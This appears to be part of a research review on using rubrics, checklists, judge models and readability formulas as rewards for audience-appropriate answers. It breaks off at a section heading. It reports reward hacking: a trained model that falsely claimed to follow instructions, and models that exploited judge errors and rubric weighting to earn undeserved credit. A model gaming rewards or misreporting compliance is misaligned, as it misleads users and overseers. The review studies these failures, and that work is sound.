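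A judge that gave only an overall grade, without a rubric, raised the IFEval score to 64.6, almost the same as with the rubric. In the 2025 experiment, an overall grade had lowered the score. The newer judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, may be good enough to detect whether responses meet IFEval's constraints without a rubric. The rubric still helped with writing, where the overall grade alone reached only 53.2.

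Xu and colleagues found another exception when they trained the base model from the 2025 study with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons in text before choosing an answer. The trained model's strict IFEval score rose from 72.5 to 73.6, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 33.5 to 53.2. They copied the older Skywork results in their tables from the 2025 study, so those results don't count as a replication.

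Rubric-ARM, the paper's own system, did better still, with 76.2 on IFEval and 56.2 on AlpacaEval. It has a rubric writer and a judge. After initial training on synthetic examples, both earn rewards when the judge picks the answer that the preference data marks as better. Preference pairs can therefore train a useful grader of constraints, as long as the grader has to state its criteria before choosing.

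Liu and Wang got the opposite result with the same reward, base model and reinforcement-learning algorithm (GRPO). Training with Rubric-ARM lowered the model's strict IFEval score from 72.1 to 63.4 but raised its score on Arena-Hard, another test of which answers a judge prefers, from 52.9 to 62.0. The trained model often claimed to have followed the instructions, a form of gaming that may have fooled the judge. Both teams found that Rubric-ARM improved IFEval scores when they trained with DPO instead of GRPO. The same reward can therefore help or harm instruction-following, depending on the training set-up.

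Checklists have also worked on a model outside the Qwen family, and without exact checks by programs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports large gains on IFEval from training Command R7B with checklists written by DeepSeek R1 and graded only by language models.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

The 2025 result looks odd next to the scores on RewardBench, where the reward models mostly beat the checklists:

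| RewardBench category | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 89.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 93.0 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Reasoning | 98.1 | 97.3 | 88.5 |

The checklists are at a slight disadvantage here because the researchers generated them without sample answers for this test. A more important reason for the mismatch is that RewardBench mostly tests other skills. Malik and colleagues found that the same Skywork model scored only 40.3% on the Precise Instruction Following section of *RewardBench 2*, where guessing gets 25%. This weakness on constraints didn't show in an average over chat, safety and reasoning.

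The same pattern holds for newer systems. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model averages 90.3 across three general benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for the rubric method, but on precise instructions alone it scores 64.1, compared with 81.9 for the rubric method.

A benchmark can predict training results much better when it tests the skill being trained. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models to improve its cultural awareness. The reward models' accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for their accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark. A good test of audience fit might likewise predict whether training with a reward model would improve audience fit, but that needs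 its own experiment.

Even a relevant benchmark is a poor guide to whether a reward model suits a particular training run. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, average accuracy on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the chosen responses. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the language model, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in the reinforcement learning.

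A benchmark with fixed answers can't test what happens when reinforcement learning moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that how well a reward model works in training depends on the spread of its scores as well as its accuracy. For example, a reward model might score the plain stroke answer 0.01 points above the technical one for every child. Its accuracy would be perfect, but in a method that uses the size of the reward, such a small gap would barely change the language model. DPO avoids this problem when a reward model only labels the pairs, because the label is the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 10.

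A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. It might prefer the plain stroke answer because it is shorter, which would be correct for this pair but would teach the language model to be brief instead of clear. *R-Align* (2026) finds some evidence that reasons matter in reward models that explain their choices. Their accuracy in choosing the right answer predicted training results only weakly. A score that also depended on whether the explanation matched a reference explanation had a correlation of 0.947 with the results on one benchmark.

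### IFEval and its successors

IFEval is becoming less useful for comparing models. Before doing their own training, Weng and colleagues measured strict IFEval scores of 83.4 for Qwen3-4B and 83.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the same models scored 29.4 and 50.8 on IFBench. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts that IFEval will eventually stop distinguishing between the leading models.

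IFEval uses 25 types of constraint and IFBench uses 58, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A model can become good at the older, more familiar types without learning to follow unfamiliar ones, which may be why its scores on the two tests differ so much. The gains from training with checklists and rubrics also seem smaller on IFBench, the harder test. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, combining the rubric, overall grade and programs added 12.1 points on IFEval and 7.9 on IFBench.

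Researchers have also begun to use AdvancedIF, which covers complex instructions, constraints carried over from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a reward that follows a written evaluation procedure beats an earlier combination of programs and a judge on IFEval and AdvancedIF, but the two tie at 27.6 on IFBench.

Programs check every constraint in IFEval and IFBench, so neither test measures audience fit.

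## Rubrics that name the reader, and how they can be gamed

A rubric can test audience fit if one of its criteria names the reader. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests how well language models respond to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each. One of its seven themes, expertise-tailored communication, covers whether the answer suits its reader, who may be a layperson or a health professional.

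### How little an audience criterion can weigh

An answer gains points for each good thing on its rubric and loses points for each bad thing. The documentation for a public version of the test gives this sample rubric about insulin treatment:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Provides safety monitoring instructions | 7 |
| Addresses needle phobia concerns | 6 |
| Explains indication for insulin therapy | 5 |
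| Recommends consulting healthcare provider for dosing | 4 |
| Gives overly complex technical explanation | −2 |
| Fabricates additional clinical information | −8 |

The score is

score = sum of the points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

The positive points here add up to 22. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but is overly technical scores (22 − 2)/22, or 0.91. A plain answer that does everything except recommend asking a healthcare provider about the dose scores 18/22, or 0.82. The technical answer scores higher even though a patient who can't follow it may not benefit from its safety instructions.

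In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort rubric criteria by what they reward. Criteria about style and communication carry 8.6% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 18.6% for safety disclaimers. In RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, they carry 11.3%. One of these style and communication criteria requires "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand".

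That is a usable audience criterion. One published HealthBench criterion is less clear: "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy." It describes the readers but doesn't say how the answer should suit them, so the grader has to guess.

### Judges are checked against physicians, not patients

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judge models with medical experts on a separate set of 100 medical prompts, which required about 3,200 decisions, each on a single criterion. They scored each model out of 100 by averaging its F1 for criteria met and its F1 for criteria not met. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and three of the strongest models of early 2026 scored between 79.7 and 80.9. These scores are in the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench.

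The scores cover all criteria together. Agreement on "jargon-free language" may well be lower, since Xie and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mostly about qualities such as clarity and rarely about facts.

A bigger problem with using physicians as the standard for this theme is that they can misjudge what a patient will understand. Physicians decide what suits a patient when they write the criteria, and experts do so again when they check the grader. A physician knows which facts a patient needs, but may forget that "haemorrhage" is a difficult word because they learned it so long ago. Even perfect agreement between the grader and physicians would show only that the grader reproduces the physicians' guess about the patient.

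Psychiatrists agreed poorly with each other when they rated language models' responses with a shared rubric, according to a study cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026).

Yue and colleagues tested whether judge models can reproduce HealthBench's rankings without its rubrics. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer each question until two of its answers differed by at least 0.1 in rubric score. Judges then read the conversation and chose the better answer without seeing the rubric. On the communication theme, three judges agreed with the rubric between 51.6% and 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

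These figures measure how well judges choose between answers, not how well language models write for patients. They also don't isolate audience fit, because a rubric in this theme can include criteria about accuracy and safety. A judge could correctly pick the answer that better suits the reader and still be marked wrong because the other answer has a higher total score. Yue and colleagues attribute the low scores to the medical knowledge required and the difficulty of telling apart two answers from the same small model.

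### Training on a rubric exploits the judge's mistakes

An occasional grading mistake matters little when a rubric is used only to test a language model, but in training, the model learns to produce whatever earns credit, including answers credited by mistake.

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on about 12,500 medical prompts with RubricHub rubrics. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

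That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, but the HealthBench score of the model trained with it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- giving full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion (36.0%)
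- crediting something that the answer implied but never stated (34.6%)
- accepting content that was only roughly what the criterion asked for (29.4%)

The second mistake seems especially likely with audience criteria. A judge model has learned the meaning of "haemorrhage" in training, so it may credit an answer with explaining the word when the answer only uses it.

### Better judging doesn't fix a rubric that rewards more

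Even the stronger judge produced a model whose answers were worse by another measure. The panel of three models compared answers from before and after training. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Its ratings without the rubric show where the trained model lost ground:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
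|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how the rubrics are weighted. In RubricHub, 90.2% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% is for being correct throughout or leaving something out. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

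Facts alone carry 70.6% of the weight in RubricHub, which is a serious problem for a reader who needs fewer of them. Suppose the rubric for the child's stroke question has that mix, and the weight for facts is split equally among ten of them. Each fact is then worth about 7 points, and style and communication together are worth 11. An answer that adds two facts about arteries gains about 14 points, so it scores higher even if it loses every point for style. The plain answer works for an 11-year-old because it leaves those facts out, but it earns no points for doing so.

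Criteria about wording probably aren't why answers get longer. Across stages of training, the share of style criteria that an answer met correlated with its length at only 0.11, compared with 0.42 for safety disclaimers and 0.47 for facts. But of all the criteria that reward inclusion, answers improved least on these, from 54.2% to 59.9%. Giving them more weight might help.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational. They didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, so they didn't test whether the balance causes the longer answers. Their results also suggest that the extra errors come mainly from extra claims. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was barely higher.

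Length also affects the ratings without a rubric. Under their instructions, the judges mark answers for conciseness and base the mark for factual correctness on the number of false claims, so a long answer gets a lower mark for correctness than a short one with the same error rate. The instructions also don't specify the reader, and a clinician looking for a thorough reference might prefer the longer answer.

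HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance. On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as before training, and their overall rating fell by only 0.24. The model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so the smaller drop must come from something other than the balance of the rubrics, such as the questions.

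### Keeping the constraint and losing the task

Programs avoid a judge's grading mistakes, but they only reward what they check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A sensible recipe has to repeat words such as "add" and "the", while a list of unrelated words with no repeats would pass the check.

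They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, with rewards only for constraints that a program can check:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model became much better at following constraints, including unfamiliar ones, but a judge model preferred its answers much less often, so the damage extended beyond prompts with awkward constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues observe that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, and they suggest adding the score of a preference-trained reward model to balance the two.

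Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench when it came out. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%. That is real progress at following unusual constraints, but a higher IFBench score doesn't show whether the recipe is any good.

The drawback can also appear in models that received no special training on constraints. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial bans, such as "Do not use any commas in your response", to 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. A judge model then compared each answer with one written without the ban and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

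| Model | No commas | No use of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −19.0% | −18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −27.0% | −22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | −60.9% | −42.1% |

Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was written under a ban, found similar losses across all eight bans. In 192 pairs examined more closely, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model lost more than its 8-billion-parameter one. However, the seven models tested are well behind today's best.

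The models could write fuller answers under the same bans. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had Llama answer freely and then rewrite its answer without the banned item, the rewrite kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when Llama had to avoid the item from the start. Before instruction training, the same models showed no consistent loss. The researchers conclude that instruction training ties helpful content to a familiar form of answer, and that the models plan a shorter answer when a ban rules out that form.

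This could affect audience fit, because a request for plain language also restricts the form of an answer. The researchers also tested more realistic restrictions, including accessibility requirements and a corporate tone, and found losses of 22% to 34%. But comparing an answer written for a child with an unrestricted one would count every omitted artery as a loss, so we also need to know whether the answer left out anything the child needed.

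How a judge grades also affects whether it notices a loss of quality. When the judge scored each answer by itself, the bans seemed to reduce quality by only 3.5% on average, compared with 23% when it compared two answers from the same model. A judge using a rubric usually grades one answer at a time, so it may miss some of this loss, but it should still notice when an answer lacks a particular fact that the rubric requires.

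### Evaluation rules that mention the audience

One response to these problems is to give judges better general rules instead of a new rubric for each prompt. Yue and colleagues examined judging errors made with automatically written rubrics and found that the most common cause was a missing criterion (34.2%), followed by a misaligned or overly rigid one (24.1%). Their reusable judging guide is meant to avoid both.

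When the user implies "a specific audience, field, or cultural perspective", the guide for judging factual questions treats details from the wrong specialty as a weakness. In its example, a user asks for nursing research topics on spinal anaesthesia. A response about patient education should beat one that compares drug doses, because comparing doses belongs to an anaesthetist's field.

The rule ranks below factual accuracy and explicit instructions. The two stroke answers are equally accurate, so the one that suits the reader better can win. But if the child also set a word limit, a plain answer slightly over it could still lose, as it did under Liu and Wang's scoring rule.

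The whole guide raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 52.2% to 64.3%, but nobody has measured how much the audience rule contributed. The communication theme of HealthBench is closer to the point. For that experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-8B's judgements to write the guide and then gave it to all three judges:

| Judge | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.60% | 52.84% |
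| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.99% | 58.16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.55% | 61.35% |

DeepSeek improved by almost 8 points, Qwen3-8B barely changed, and the larger Qwen model got slightly worse. So the guide doesn't reliably bring judges' rankings closer to those from physicians' rubrics, even on conversations chosen to test communication. Yue and colleagues haven't yet used their guides as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to exploit them.

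### Penalties discovered during training

Nobody can list in advance every way an answer might become bloated or misleading. Baldo and colleagues therefore keep a preference-trained reward model as the main reward and add penalties as problems appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses along with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every response for the listed habits, and the reward becomes

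reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system drops a penalty once none of the responses checked in a training step trigger it.

They tried this on counselling conversations, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a test of mental health support rated from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.84. In creative writing, the final score was 56.0 out of 100 without penalties and 60.8 with them.

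In several of the discovered habits, the model fails to consider the reader. Without penalties, it gave patients unrequested lectures on symptoms, asked several questions at once, and padded simple exercises with explanations of how they work. By the end of training, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 listed habits, and about 60% began with "Okay".

Correcting the reward model beforehand didn't prevent this. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected response showed one of the discovered habits, and trained a new reward model. Training on its scores led to the same rise and fall on MindEval, mostly through different habits.

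Penalties could in principle correct a ranking that favors the wrong answer for a child. In the earlier example, the technical stroke answer still scored 0.7 higher than the plain one when the prompt named an 11-year-old as the reader. A penalty for unexplained terms would cut that lead to 0.2, and a second penalty for unrequested detail would put the plain answer ahead by 0.3.

But the system has to find the problem first. Each sample covers 16 prompts, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two of them. If 1% of prompts come from children, the chance that a sample contains two or more such prompts is

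1 − 0.99^16 − 16 × 0.01 × 0.99^15 ≈ 0.011

A run of 200 steps has 40 samples, so the chance that at least one qualifies is about 36%. A habit that harms only a small group of readers could easily last the whole run. Sampling more of those readers' prompts would be a simple fix.

A penalty can also be wrong for some readers. The counselling list penalises casual openings such as "Nice." and "Okay, so", which might put a teenager at ease. The gains held up with three different judge models, but a language model played the patients in MindEval. The evidence so far comes from psychologists' preferences and language models' ratings, and includes no reports from patients on whether the replies suited them.

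### Combining rewards and setting priorities

Baldo and colleagues argue for keeping the preference score because it can capture qualities that are hard to write down. *VerIF* (2025) instead combines programs with a judge model, and reports results with either one left out of the reward. One of its tests, CFBench, covers many kinds of constraints.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
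| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge alone | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Programs alone | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Removing the judge lowered the CFBench score by 13 points, while removing the programs lowered the IFEval score by about 8 points. The judge covers requirements such as style, so it is the part that could assess audience fit.

Adding rewards together still lets extra facts make up for poor fit, as in the insulin example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by dividing criteria into essential and additional ones. If an answer fails any essential criterion, its reward is zero, however well it does on the rest. If "suits an 11-year-old" had been essential, the technical stroke answer would have earned nothing for its facts about arteries.

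Compared with rewarding only the final answer, their method raised average scores on 15 tests that combine images and text, for example from 76.4 to 77.7 with one training set. Those gains come from several changes at once, and most of the tests have answers that can be checked exactly. For audience fit, an all-or-nothing rule would depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly failed one in five suitable answers, a fifth of the good answers to children would score zero. In the insulin rubric, the same mistake would lower an answer's score by 2 points out of 22.

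## Readability formulas as a measure and as a reward

A judge model can be wrong about whether an answer suits a child, but a program that counts words and syllables gets the same result every time. The best-known formula of this kind is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived in 1975 for US Navy personnel:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

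The result is a US school grade, and an 11-year-old is usually in grade 5 or 6. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word gets 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or grade 11.1. If an editor splits every sentence in half, the average length falls to 10 words and the grade to 7.2, even though the words are no easier.

Choosing shorter words has a smaller effect. In a 100-word answer, replacing a three-syllable word with a one-syllable word lowers the grade by only 0.24. The formula also doesn't measure how familiar a word is, so "tube" and "stent" count as equally easy because each has one syllable.

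Flesch Reading Ease combines the same two averages with different weights, and a higher score means an easier text. Coleman-Liau counts letters instead of syllables. Dale-Chall comes closest to measuring vocabulary, because it uses the percentage of a text's words that are not on a list of 3,000 words most fifth-graders know.

### How well formulas match readers' ratings

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The ratings, from 1 to 5 for ease of reading, came from an earlier study by August and colleagues.

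| Scorer | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.16 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall, the best formula | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest language model | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model | 0.56 |

A straight-line fit accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings for Flesch-Kincaid (the square of its correlation), 14% for Dale-Chall and 31% for the best language model. With only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.4. The language models' figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of three prompts, chosen on the same 60 summaries. Even so, Flesch-Kincaid was the most common readability measure in the 18 papers on plain language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed.

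The formulas' weights may be part of the problem. Flesch Reading Ease gives word length almost three times as much weight relative to sentence length as Flesch-Kincaid does, and it matched the ratings better.

One of the summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 on average, and all five language models gave it 4 or 4.5, but six of the eight formulas placed it at college level or above. Long words raise the grade level, and the formulas don't measure whether a term is explained. The summary explains that ARDS is "a very serious lung disease", but those five words make the sentence longer, which can raise the grade level further.

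The opposite error is more worrying when the formula is used as a reward. Flesch-Kincaid gave grade 10.0 to a medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid, partly because it uses short abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE". It gave grade 16.5 to a summary for children about making electricity from artificial leaves that move in the wind. Llama 3.3 70B rated the abstract 1 out of 5 and the children's summary 4. A reward based only on the formula would favor the abstract, even for an 11-year-old reader.

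Averages over thousands of texts show the same problem. Cachola and colleagues graded the readability of ten collections of summaries. Flesch-Kincaid rated a set of 6,440 computer science abstracts for experts as the second easiest, after the collection for children, while Llama ranked the same abstracts as the hardest to read.

Cachola and colleagues limit their conclusions to summaries of scientific articles for adults who aren't experts, and exclude judgements about whether school material suits an age group. Their conclusions may therefore not apply to the child in the stroke example. An adult who finds the ARDS summary easy has probably met "diagnosis" and "noninvasive" before, but an 11-year-old may not have. For the child, a high grade level from a readability formula might be more accurate than the adults' rating.

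### Results on other kinds of text

Formulas did better in *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), which compared readability measures on five datasets. The figures below are absolute values of Kendall's tau, because one dataset gives easier texts higher scores.

| Texts | Flesch grade level | Number of difficult words | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
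| Excerpts from books and Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Human-curated answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science explanations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The formula is weakest on scientific summaries, where its tau of 0.15 means it orders roughly 58% of pairs correctly. Counting difficult words worked better than the Flesch grade on four of the five datasets. That count also had the best average rank of any traditional measure, at 8.6, but the three versions of the judge model did better, with average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2.

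The labels for the scientific summaries and the school explanations record the level that a writer or a curriculum intended, not readers' opinions. The labels for the book excerpts have a firmer basis, because about 1,100 people compared the excerpts in pairs and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into scores.

Belem and colleagues also examined people's reasons for saying that an explanation suited elementary school, high school or graduate readers. Wording was the most common reason. For elementary school, people often pointed to examples and analogies, and for the higher levels they often mentioned when students would learn the topic. A formula can measure some differences in wording, but it can't measure whether an analogy is good or whether a child has studied the topic.

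When Belem and colleagues used Llama as a judge and asked it for a score from 0 to 100, it marked texts down for numbers and for names such as "The Barber of Seville". It also gave 81.3% of the school explanations one of three scores. Such coarse scores might be good enough to separate a first-grade text from a twelfth-grade one, but as a reward they would produce many ties between similar answers.

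### Eye movements instead of ratings

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, measured how easily people read a text from their eye movements rather than by asking them afterwards. In the study, 638 adults read paragraphs from Guardian articles, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back.

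For each paragraph and sentence, the researchers calculated how much the simplification changed these measures and how much it changed the score from a formula or language model. A good readability score should change most where the simplification helped readers most. Because this test compares versions of the same text, a formula gets no credit for scoring an article about physics as harder than one about pets. This is closer to how a reward is used than a comparison of unrelated texts, since rewards are used to compare different answers to the same question.

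Formulas, commercial school systems and language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all predicted the changes poorly. Several simple properties of words did better, and the best overall was surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word has a surprisal of 1 if its probability is one half, and 10 if its probability is 1 in 1,024. A language model with only 70 million parameters was enough to calculate surprisal. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau were again the strongest of the traditional formulas. Most formulas did better without controls for content, so part of their usual success comes from differences in topic.

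The simplifications reduced reading time modestly, by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. No children took part. Ease of reading is also only part of audience fit, since a person can quickly read an answer that leaves out what they needed. Still, the result gives reason not to rely on a judge model just because it agrees with people's ratings.

### Asking for a particular grade

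The American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade level or lower for patient materials, so many researchers have asked language models to rewrite leaflets to a target grade. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies of this kind. The most common models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reached their targets this often:

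| Target | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 4 of 10 attempts | 2 of 7 |
| Grade 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Grade 8 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-4 did worse at grade 8 than at grade 6, although grade 6 should be harder to reach. This may be because the attempts come from different studies, which used different leaflets, prompts and formulas. The choice of formula can decide whether a text meets its target, since the formulas placed the ARDS summary anywhere from ninth grade to above college level. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

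A lower reading grade didn't guarantee a clear leaflet. In the few studies that examined both, GPT-4 improved at least one readability score in all nine analyses and made no factual errors in the six that checked for them. Experts judged the leaflets understandable in only three of six analyses. Krenn and colleagues found no study that tested the leaflets on lay readers.

Describing the reader doesn't always help either. Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*, first tried a prompt in which a person with no medical training asked for a simpler version of a text about stroke treatment, but readability got worse. A shorter prompt that asked for simple language without losing content worked better. With that prompt, Microsoft Copilot lowered the average grade level of 60 German medical texts from 11.2 to 9.0 and ChatGPT-4o lowered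 it to 10.6, while Le Chat raised it to 11.7. None reached the recommended average of grade 8, although the prompt didn't name a grade.

Models can also write too simply. For *REPQA*, a test of public-health answers, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for short answers at a fifth-grade level, which they treated as a Flesch-Kincaid score of about 6. On questions asking for advice, 18 of the 25 scored below 6, and one averaged 2.8. When the researchers asked four models for scores of 6, 9, 12 and 15, the answers became harder to read as the target rose but fell well short of the higher targets.

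*ELI-Why* (2025) found a similar problem when people judged GPT-4's explanations of "why" questions, written for elementary school, high school and graduate readers. The explanations often failed to match their intended level, and were particularly uninformative for advanced learners. Automatic measures showed that explanations from several model families had much the same narrow range of complexity across grade levels. A child and a neurologist may therefore get answers that are too similar, even if both state their level.

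### Training with readability as the reward

Qiu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make answers more readable. Their reward is

reward = −(distance of the grade from 6 + percentage of medical terms + 50 if the answer isn't useful)

The medical terms come from a list of 2,058 words and phrases. A language model decides whether an answer is useful, and rejects refusals and answers that only rephrase the question. Here are three invented answers to the child's stroke question:

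| Answer | Grade | Medical terms | Reward without the usefulness check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 7 | 2% | −3 | −3 |
| Technical explanation | 14 | 12% | −20 | −20 |
| "There are many causes, so it is a good idea to ask your doctor about this." | 6.9 | 0% | −0.9 | −50.9 |

The usefulness check keeps the empty answer from scoring highest, but it doesn't test whether an answer is correct or complete. An answer with one useful fact can pass, and adding a second earns no extra reward.

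The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. They also tried a token-adapted version, which concentrates the penalty for medical terms on the terms themselves by giving their tokens three times the weight of other tokens.

This weighting can discourage medical terms even in a good answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, four of them in medical terms, and its penalty for those terms is 4 when the group average is 8. After the weighting, each medical token has a penalty of about 11 and each other token about 3.7. Training then makes the medical tokens less likely and the rest of the answer more likely, whether or not the answer explains the terms.

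Token-adapted training lowered the average grade by 41.4% and the share of medical terms by 73.3% compared with the original models' ordinary answers. But asking for plain answers already lowers the grade a great deal, so answers to such prompts are the better comparison.

To measure accuracy, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a multiple-choice question from each reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then had to answer it using only the response under test. A response that left out the relevant fact therefore counted as wrong. Each cell below gives the result for prompting, then for token-adapted training:

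| Model and type of question | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, advice | 5.2, 5.4 | 2.7%, 1.4% | 73.0%, 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 6.6, 5.9 | 3.5%, 2.0% | 74.6%, 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, definitions | 6.5, 5.7 | 3.8%, 2.2% | 86.6%, 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasons | 6.0, 6.1 | 4.1%, 2.3% | 82.6%, 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, advice | 3.6, 5.3 | 2.3%, 0.9% | 69.8%, 75.5% |
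| Qwen2.5 7B, facts | 5.0, 5.5 | 3.2%, 0.9% | 69.2%, 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, definitions | 4.9, 6.3 | 3.7%, 1.7% | 85.1%, 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasons | 4.4, 5.1 | 3.6%, 0.8% | 79.7%, 82.6% |

Llama became less accurate on every type of question, although its reading grade barely changed on advice and reasons. Qwen became more accurate. Its prompted answers were too simple, and the reward penalises a grade below 6 as much as one above it, so training made them slightly harder to read. This is a good reason to reward closeness to a target instead of the lowest possible grade. Even so, Qwen's ordinary answers, with no request for simplicity, were 1.5 to 10 points more accurate than its answers after training.

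In one example, the trained model's answer about cholesterol drugs named statins but merged several other kinds into a single vague sentence. The answer would score lower on the accuracy test if the test question were about one of those other kinds. Leaving out their names might be sensible for a patient who only wants a general idea, but a patient who takes one of these drugs needs to know about it.

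The target grade is 6 for every question, so the grade and medical-term parts of the reward favor plain language whatever the prompt. This makes sense in a service for the general public, but it would also favor answering the neurologist in the same language as the child. A reward for audience fit would need to take its target from the prompt.

### Rewards that check vocabulary and meaning

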